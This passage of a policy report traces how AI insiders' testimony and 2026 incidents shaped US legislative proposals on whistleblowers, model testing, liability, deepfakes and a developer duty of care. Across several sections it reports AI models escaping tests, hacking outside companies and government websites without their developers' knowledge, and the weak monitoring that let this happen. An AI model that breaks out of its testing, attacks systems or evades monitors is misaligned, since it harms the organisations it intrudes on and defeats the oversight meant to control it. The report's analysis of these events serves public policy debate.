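The two sponsors have since proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had partially endorsed the bill by October 2026, but many Democrats rejected it because it, too, would override state laws.

### Did the testimony lead to the Act?

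Three of the Act's seven Senate sponsors had questioned the witnesses in September 2024. Hawley asked about Altman's honesty and about China, Klobuchar about journalism and elections, and Blackburn about privacy, AI agents and musicians. None of them asked about whistleblowers, though they may still have learned about the problem from the testimony.

The other sponsors have clearer reasons that predate the hearing. Schatz led the July 2024 letter asking OpenAI to stop enforcing its non-disparagement agreements. Grassley wrote to the company on 1 August, after whistleblowers gave his office their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. When his office reported the 22 groups' support, it mentioned that letter but not the hearing. Coons said he had "long been concerned" that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators do, according to his office.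 He linked the Act to his earlier bill to open up data held by technology platforms. His announcement does not mention any of the witnesses.

The 22 groups supporting the bill also cited the June 2024 open letter by current and former AI employees. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the signatories "the heart and soul of accountability" in the National Whistleblower Center's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. The signatories had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover dangers that were still legal, three months before Saunders, Toner and Blumenthal discussed the same gap at the hearing.

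Saunders both signed the open letter and testified, so the influence of the two cannot be fully separated. The Act's coverage of reports about the theft of AI models may owe more to his testimony, since he raised the issue with the senators and the letter did not mention it. But many members were already worried about Chinese theft, and Coons's announcement does not mention theft, so it does not help trace the provision.

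Grassley would probably have introduced a similar bill even if the hearing had never taken place. It seems much less likely that he would have done so without the insiders, who gave him the evidence for his first letter. They influenced the Act mostly through an open letter, a complaint to a regulator and leaks to the press.

### Testing instead of licences

Saunders wanted people outside the company to test AI models before and after release. Harris went further and asked for licences. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to what Saunders wanted. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing them.

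The programme would assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that these include loss of control, the use of a system as a weapon by a foreign adversary, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. The last three would please people who share Mitchell's and Harris's concerns, but would be hard to test for. A model's effect on jobs, for example, depends on how employers use it after its release.

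The Department of Energy is a reasonable answer to Durbin's 2024 question about the government's expertise, because its national laboratories have powerful computers and long experience with dangerous technology. It would still have to compete with the salaries Mitchell described to him.

Hawley and Blumenthal had published their framework for an AI law in September 2023, a year before they heard from Saunders and Toner. It already called for an oversight body and licences, so the senators clearly had the idea before the testimony, though the testimony may have strengthened their commitment. The bill replaces the licence with compulsory tests. This retreat from the framework may be sensible, given Toner's warning that nobody had an agreed method for assessing the risks. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, a year after the bill's introduction, Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support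 it.

President Trump has preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026 he signed an order asking developers to let the government review their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that included controls and audits. Trump called them "morally binding", Roll Call reported. Harris had seen little progress on the companies' earlier promises to the White House. The new commitments cover more, but companies still face no penalty for breaking them.

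Anthropic also drafted its own bill and sent it to a few congressional offices in October 2026. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the confidential draft, which Politico had obtained. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. These evaluators resemble the licensed auditors that Toner proposed in 2024. But the department could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to be on about the same scale as in California's SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

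Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a campaign group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. He has a point about the word "imminent", because an early warning like Saunders's, which called o1 a first step towards biological weapons risk, would not meet such a test. Anthropic responded that it would reconsider the thresholds.

### Liability

Toner told Kennedy in 2024 that it was unclear how courts would handle liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs or missing warnings.

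The bill came less than two weeks after another hearing, in mid-September, at which parents told Hawley's subcommittee about chatbots that had harmed their children. Their testimony is much more likely to have prompted the bill than anything the OpenAI insiders said a year earlier, although the 2023 framework also included liability. Durbin had also questioned the 2024 witnesses, but not about liability.

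On 29 September 2026 Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, and users liable for deploying an AI agent recklessly. It would also clarify that the criminal laws against hacking apply when a company or user has an agent commit the crime. He argued that if a reckless product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

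Hawley held a hearing on the subject the next day, so the testimony could not have prompted the bill. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. According to Roll Call, the hearing and the bill came as companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside systems, including government websites. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

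Another witness, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave a better answer to Kennedy's 2024 question about why existing law was not enough. Ohm thought it often was enough. Courts have been adapting liability rules to new situations for centuries, and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Criminal law is less suitable, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, and legislators wrote that requirement with human defendants in mind. Ohm still wanted Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which would let victims win without proving that a company was careless. That would matter most in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where an outside victim would struggle to find out what precautions the developer had taken.

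Trahan published her own draft liability bill in October. The bill would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Stolen models and the government's testers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not make a company fix the weak security that an engineer had reported. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would go a little further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. It would also set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements, but a company might be able to satisfy the publication requirement with a weak plan.

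Those provisions closely follow California's SB 53, and Trahan's office said the draft would turn state safety laws into federal ones. If Saunders influenced them at all, the influence was probably indirect. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also filed a smaller measure, an amendment to the 2027 defence bill on working together against security threats to AI. The amendment is listed in the Congressional Record.

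In 2024, Padilla and Toner talked about whether the AI Safety Institute had the money and staff it needed. The government has since renamed it twice. Lau and colleagues report that by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

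Congress has not yet given the centre a permanent basis in law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would do this, and it incorporates Indiana Republican Todd Young's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Young and Maria Cantwell introduced an earlier version in April 2024, and the Commerce Committee approved it that July. The insiders therefore joined this debate late as well. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund it adequately every year.

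DLA Piper lists two more bills in the same package that match requests Mitchell made. One would expand public access to computing resources for AI research, an idea that was already before Congress in 2023. The other, by the Delaware Democrat Sarah McBride, concerns how developers evaluate and document their models, which was the purpose of the model cards Mitchell helped invent. McBride's bill came after the hearing, but the shared subject is weak evidence that Mitchell inspired it, since model cards had been common in the industry for years.

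### Deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI topics and was last updated in August. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, four days after Grassley introduced the whistleblower bill. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

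Steptoe names Ted Cruz and Representative María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, as the sponsors of the Take It Down Act. Klobuchar was Cruz's main Democratic partner. They introduced the bill in June 2024, after teenage girls and their families had described what nonconsensual intimate images did to them. Three months later, Harris told the senators about an image generator trained on pictures of child sexual abuse. The law does not regulate how developers train such generators or require the hard-to-remove labels that Harris wanted.

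It doesn't cover election deepfakes either, unless they are sexual. Klobuchar's two bills on AI in elections did not reach the Senate floor in time, as she had feared, and both lapsed in January 2025.

The Act deals with sexual deepfakes, where a victim can show exactly what happened to her and almost nobody will publicly defend the person who did it. By contrast, an engineer who reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is asking Congress to act on her judgement.

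### Loss of control and a duty of care

Senators asked very little about loss of control in 2024, but by September 2026 their leaders were negotiating over it. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was discussing a bill with Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar, the top Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026) got the details from a Senate aide and lobbyists and reported them in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

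Under the proposal, developers would owe a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was doing so, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were considering giving federal courts a role if the government wanted to block a model it thought unsafe. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

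Much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable", which the negotiators had not publicly defined. In ordinary negligence cases, courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, but that could be a poor guide here. If companies try only to stay ahead of the slowest runner, as Harris said, and every developer rushes its safety tests, a rushed test may start to look reasonable. Government auditors could help by judging a model on what they find in it, if they have enough time and access.

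Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models", which she had not raised when she questioned the insiders two years earlier. Cruz had changed even more. In May 2025 he was pleased that Altman and three other executives opposed heavy regulation, but now he was discussing whether the government should be able to audit their companies.

Probably neither of them was responding to old testimony. Models had escaped from tests and attacked real companies that summer. In the week before Rozen's report, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had left Anthropic partly because people there feared AI could kill everyone. Rozen links the growing alarm in Washington to Coxon's resignation. The talks may have begun earlier, and several chief executives were also calling for slower development by then, so no single warning can be given all the credit.

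The biggest obstacle was Trump, who said the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign such a bill. Congress could override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly. By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin thought a deal on the Thune and Klobuchar bill was far off and did not expect any of the main AI proposals to pass that year.

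There were many other proposals by then. Cantwell published a framework for "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by the government and independent experts. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, previewed a bill to create a federal agency that would set standards and an emergency switch for shutting models down. Guthrie said he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. A switch would help only if someone noticed the problem in time and the model had not already copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

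Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most far-reaching bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None of the four witnesses in 2024 had asked for a ban, and their requests look modest compared with some proposals their successors now support.

### Claims, measures and furthest known stage

The sponsors column gives the main sponsors or, for the duty of care, the main negotiators.

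| Claim | Measure | Sponsors | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees cannot safely report dangers | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley and Coons; Obernolte and Lieu in the House | In committee; submitted as a defence bill amendment in June 2026 |
| Employees cannot safely report dangers | American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu and Obernolte | Introduced in April 2026 |
| AI needs outside tests or licences | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in September 2025 |
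| Developers should pay for harm | AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Developers should pay for harm | Bill on attacks by AI agents | Hawley | Announced in September 2026 |
| Someone could steal a lab's models | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft in June 2026 |
| The AI Safety Institute needs resources | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Young | Introduced in 2026 and included in the Great American AI Act draft |
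| Deepfakes cause sexual harm | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz and Klobuchar; Salazar in the House | Became law in May 2025 |
| Deepfakes threaten elections | Two bills on AI in elections | Klobuchar, with Hawley on one and Murkowski on the other | Approved by the Rules Committee in 2024, then lapsed |
| People could lose control of AI | Duty of care for developers | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Under negotiation in autumn 2026 |
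| Superintelligence could cause extinction | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Proposed by October 2026 |

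## Do insiders' warnings change what Congress does?

Congress has passed almost nothing that the AI insiders asked for. That alone doesn't show that it ignored them, because most bills fail regardless of the evidence for them. Two other cases allow a fairer comparison. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, testified that the company knew its products were harming teenagers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Members responded far more strongly to both than to Saunders and Toner, but neither warning seems to have produced a federal law.

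| | Haugen, 2021 | AI company insiders, 2024 to 2025 | Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Thousands of pages of internal documents | Mostly sworn accounts; some internal documents about Meta | A personal account, which current colleagues backed |
| Audience | A newspaper series and national television | Mostly the technology and political press | More than 100 million views on X, then national television |
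| Members who responded | Senators of both parties, led by Blumenthal and Blackburn | Mostly those at the hearings | Dozens within days, mostly Democrats |
| Resulting federal law | None by August 2026, though one bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 | None; several bills introduced | None |

### Haugen's documents

Haugen copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left Facebook in 2021. She gave them to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Wall Street Journal based a series of articles on them. In one presentation, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook could not deny having done the research, but it replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues.

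Haugen testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, with Blackburn as its senior Republican. Four months later the two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors. Bereaved parents also campaigned for the bill for years, so Haugen was not the only influence on it. But her influence is easier to trace than that of Saunders or Toner, because the senators who heard her testify wrote the bill.

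A Senate committee approved that bill unanimously in 2022, but it never reached the floor, although Democrats controlled both chambers. The Senate passed a later version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In June 2026 the House passed its own package of online safety bills 267 to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out the duty of care, which senators call essential. Several of them described the House bills as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

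A Senate committee again approved the Kids Online Safety Act unanimously in August 2026, sending it to the floor, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Unless they do so before 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse again. Blumenthal had cited the 91 to 3 vote in 2024 as a reason for hope about AI legislation. That vote now looks more like a warning, because Haugen had better evidence than any AI insider and a cause that was easier to support, and her side had still not won nearly five years later.

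Documents did affect what senators could ask. In 2025, Hawley could confront Meta with internal messages that Sarah Wynn-Williams had supplied. Saunders offered only his word that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4, and no senator pursued the claim. An insider at a frontier lab also has more reason than Haugen had to leave documents behind, because a detailed account of weak security could help a thief.

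### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026). He quit Anthropic after only four months there. On 8 September he wrote on X that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The post drew more than 100 million views within days. That figure counts views rather than people, and many readers were presumably outside the United States, but no congressional hearing on AI had reached anything like that audience. The following Sunday he appeared on a national political programme (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

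Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "in the next few years". Two years earlier, the four people who signed the June 2024 open letter while they still worked at OpenAI had all stayed anonymous, and their warning was much less alarming.

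Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Among the few Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI, while Nathaniel Moran, who had asked Jack Clark about red lines in 2025, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Ted Lieu had privately suggested one to the House Democratic leadership, but some members disliked the idea because it might take work away from their own committees.

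Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with members joining in who seldom speak forcefully in debates about AI. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. According to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), the speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

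Coxon may have hurried Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar in their negotiations over a duty of care for AI developers, or made them readier to talk about the bill, but he did not start their work. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while". Some accounts gave Coxon too much credit. The News International wrote that his post had brought three senators, apparently these three, from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation.

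Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress as of early October. The five witnesses at Hawley's 30 September hearing on rogue AI agents included Daniel Kokotajlo but not Coxon. Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. He told the council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in extinction (Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Saunders's 10% forecast is not directly comparable, because it was about whether a dangerous system would exist, not whether people would lose control of it.

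The council also got companies to agree to send representatives to its hearing, which Hawley had failed to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed. SpaceX's AI division ignored the council's requests and received a subpoena, but a spokesperson for Menin did not expect it to send anyone (Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

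Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none could. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer's answer was reasonable, since nobody can yet quantify the risk well, but it was also a striking concession for a company to make about its own industry.

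Menin has proposed a bill that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such reward. The council is also considering bills on liability and outside testing, though a city can do little about a model that a company trains elsewhere.

### Why the reaction was larger in 2026

Toner told senators in 2024 that people inside the labs feared human extinction, and hardly anyone asked her about it. The warning had become somewhat starker by 2026, but that is unlikely to explain why dozens of members responded to Coxon when so few had responded to Toner.

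Visible incidents probably explain more of what Congress does than insiders' warnings do. In 2024 a doubtful senator could dismiss loss of control as speculation. By September 2026, AI models had broken into several real companies, and members were demanding hearings before Coxon said anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter to Dario Amodei about three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Casar and his fellow signatories wanted oversight hearings and a full investigation. Lori Trahan also called for hearings, saying, "We can’t run AI safety on the honor system" (CFO Dive).

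A week after Coxon's post, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a passage in which they said the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm AI agents could do to computer systems. A senator can cite an incident like this without having to trust an insider's forecast.

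Yet the incidents had been public for weeks, and the members who responded first mostly already worked on AI. The wider reaction came within days of Coxon's post. Congress heard insiders without dramatic incidents in 2024 and saw incidents without a famous insider in the summer of 2026, but it reacted broadly only when it had both. More capable models contributed to both the incidents and the warning's credibility, since a weaker model could not have carried out the attacks and fewer people would have believed a warning about one. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and the public agreement of Coxon's colleagues may have mattered as much as any of them.

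The political scientist John Kingdon's research on how issues reach the government's attention supports this combination. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy and found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has more effect when people already suspect a problem, somebody has a proposal ready, and the political moment is favourable. Kingdon studied agendas in general rather than the effect of testimony, but his theory fits AI in 2026 quite well. The earlier insiders had helped members prepare proposals, and the incidents and Coxon gave those members an occasion to promote them.

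The election is a weaker explanation for the reaction. The midterms were eight weeks away when Coxon resigned, and candidates had good reason to comment on a story so many voters had seen. But Toner and Saunders had testified seven weeks before a presidential election, and members did not rush to respond. The election did affect what members could do next. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the election, so Democrats could blame the Republican leadership for inaction and promise to act in 2027. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be a top priority for the next Congress.

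### Why attention did not become law

Party leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and in September 2026 the most influential leaders did not want a broad AI bill. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. He scheduled a narrow bill about data centres instead. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later, after Trump met AI executives at the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

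Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee had moved little by his hearing at the end of the month. Although Kokotajlo appeared before them, the senators divided largely along party lines. Rick Scott of Florida talked repeatedly about the threat from the Chinese Communist Party. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must not fall behind China, Roll Call reported. Another Florida Republican, Ashley Moody, did ask about incident reporting and transparency. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, and Andy Kim of New Jersey thought more people now understood that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

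Solender suggests that Congress still passes bipartisan laws mainly in crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The gun law is the best parallel, because Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed people who follow computer security, but they had no victims like those in Uvalde, and most voters had lost nothing.

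According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control, with the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. This removes one obstacle, but its effect may be limited. The Kids Online Safety Act stalled under Democratic leaders in 2022, and Trump can still veto bills. AI safety will also compete for attention with other technology scandals. In late November, members of both parties were demanding answers about the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls and the reinstatement of its chief executive.

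### Doubts about insiders

One House member, the top Democrat on a committee, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker, who spoke to Solender anonymously, added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still wanted Congress to understand AI better, and supported a select committee partly so that other people could do the work.

Members of Congress hear from many people who say that disaster is near, and they have no way to check a forecast of extinction. The insiders' estimates also vary widely. Coxon thinks loss of control is more likely than not. *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hubinger has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These are different outcomes, so the estimates don't strictly contradict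 one another, but nobody has shown how to derive any of them. If the decade ends without a catastrophe, many people will remember that Coxon named a date and forget that he said only that AI "could" kill everyone by then, and the next insider may find it harder to get people to listen, even with better evidence.

Former employees may also have a grievance or a view they held before they took the job. People who already fear AI often go into safety research, so their alarm may have little to do with what they saw at work. Ten safety researchers who shared a view before they were hired are not ten independent witnesses to it. After they leave, some build careers on their warnings. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop and would matter less if everyone thought the danger was small. Coxon fits this description less well because he built models.

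Warnings about AI can also benefit a company by impressing investors, as John Thickstun suggested about OpenAI, or by leading to safety rules that an established company can afford but a small competitor cannot. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and investors were discussing a value of almost $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and wrote to him in October to ask how he could invite Americans to invest while warning that the product might kill them.

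Moreno's complaint does not fit easily with the theory that alarm is good marketing, because he thought the warnings were frightening the public and distracting it from what AI could do for national security. Amodei may have been sincere, or he may have calculated that candour would eventually help his company, and his statements alone are not enough to tell which. The company's interest is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and it is hard to see how Anthropic benefited from its own researcher resigning and saying this publicly.

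The usual reply to these doubts is that insiders have risked or given up money to speak. Coxon gave up his equity, and Kokotajlo had been prepared to do the same. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, though slightly weaker for Coxon. Companies often make new employees wait a year before they own any shares, so after four months he may have lost only the prospect of them. Sincerity also does not make a forecast accurate, and people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

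Insiders know facts that outsiders cannot get. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, found this account in a letter from House Democrats, who took it from the New York Times. OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. If both accounts are right, the two employees had identified a real weakness that the company could have fixed. Congress could use that information without sharing their views about extinction, but only if it heard it in time.

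A sceptical member can therefore discount an insider's forecast and still take the facts they report seriously. The anonymous Democrat's objection applies to Coxon's predictions, but it applies much less to a report of missing monitoring, stolen credentials or a test that managers cut short, because investigators can check such a report against company records.

### OpenAI's dismissals and the House letter

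OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in early October 2026, giving their colleagues a reason to hesitate before sharing such facts. The company said it had reached its conclusion about sensitive information after "a thorough investigation", CBS News reported. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out and said its work required a high degree of trust, but it did not explain what the three had done.

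The researchers gave their side in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on how to keep advanced models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, since OpenAI had brought the group in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In the letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

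Constantin reports that OpenAI acted after it checked the researchers' personal phones. The three had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research at the time, on the messaging app Signal, with a setting that makes messages disappear. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also leave both sides without a full record of what was said.

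The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. Balesni does not deny sharing materials, and OpenAI has not publicly said that he shared a particular secret, so they may disagree about who decides whether a document is still sensitive after someone has edited it. A company is entitled to set rules about this, but OpenAI's position would be stronger if it described the breach in general terms. Its remaining safety staff need to know what they may discuss with an outside evaluator, and without such a description the cautious choice is to discuss nothing.

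Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies.

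The 20 Democrats had some reason to doubt that they would get full answers. Casar had written to OpenAI earlier about the Hugging Face attack, and its reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees who had warned executives beforehand. As members of the minority, the Democrats could not compel Altman to respond. From January, a committee with a Democratic chair could subpoena the company's investigation file, although it may be unable to obtain any messages that have already disappeared.
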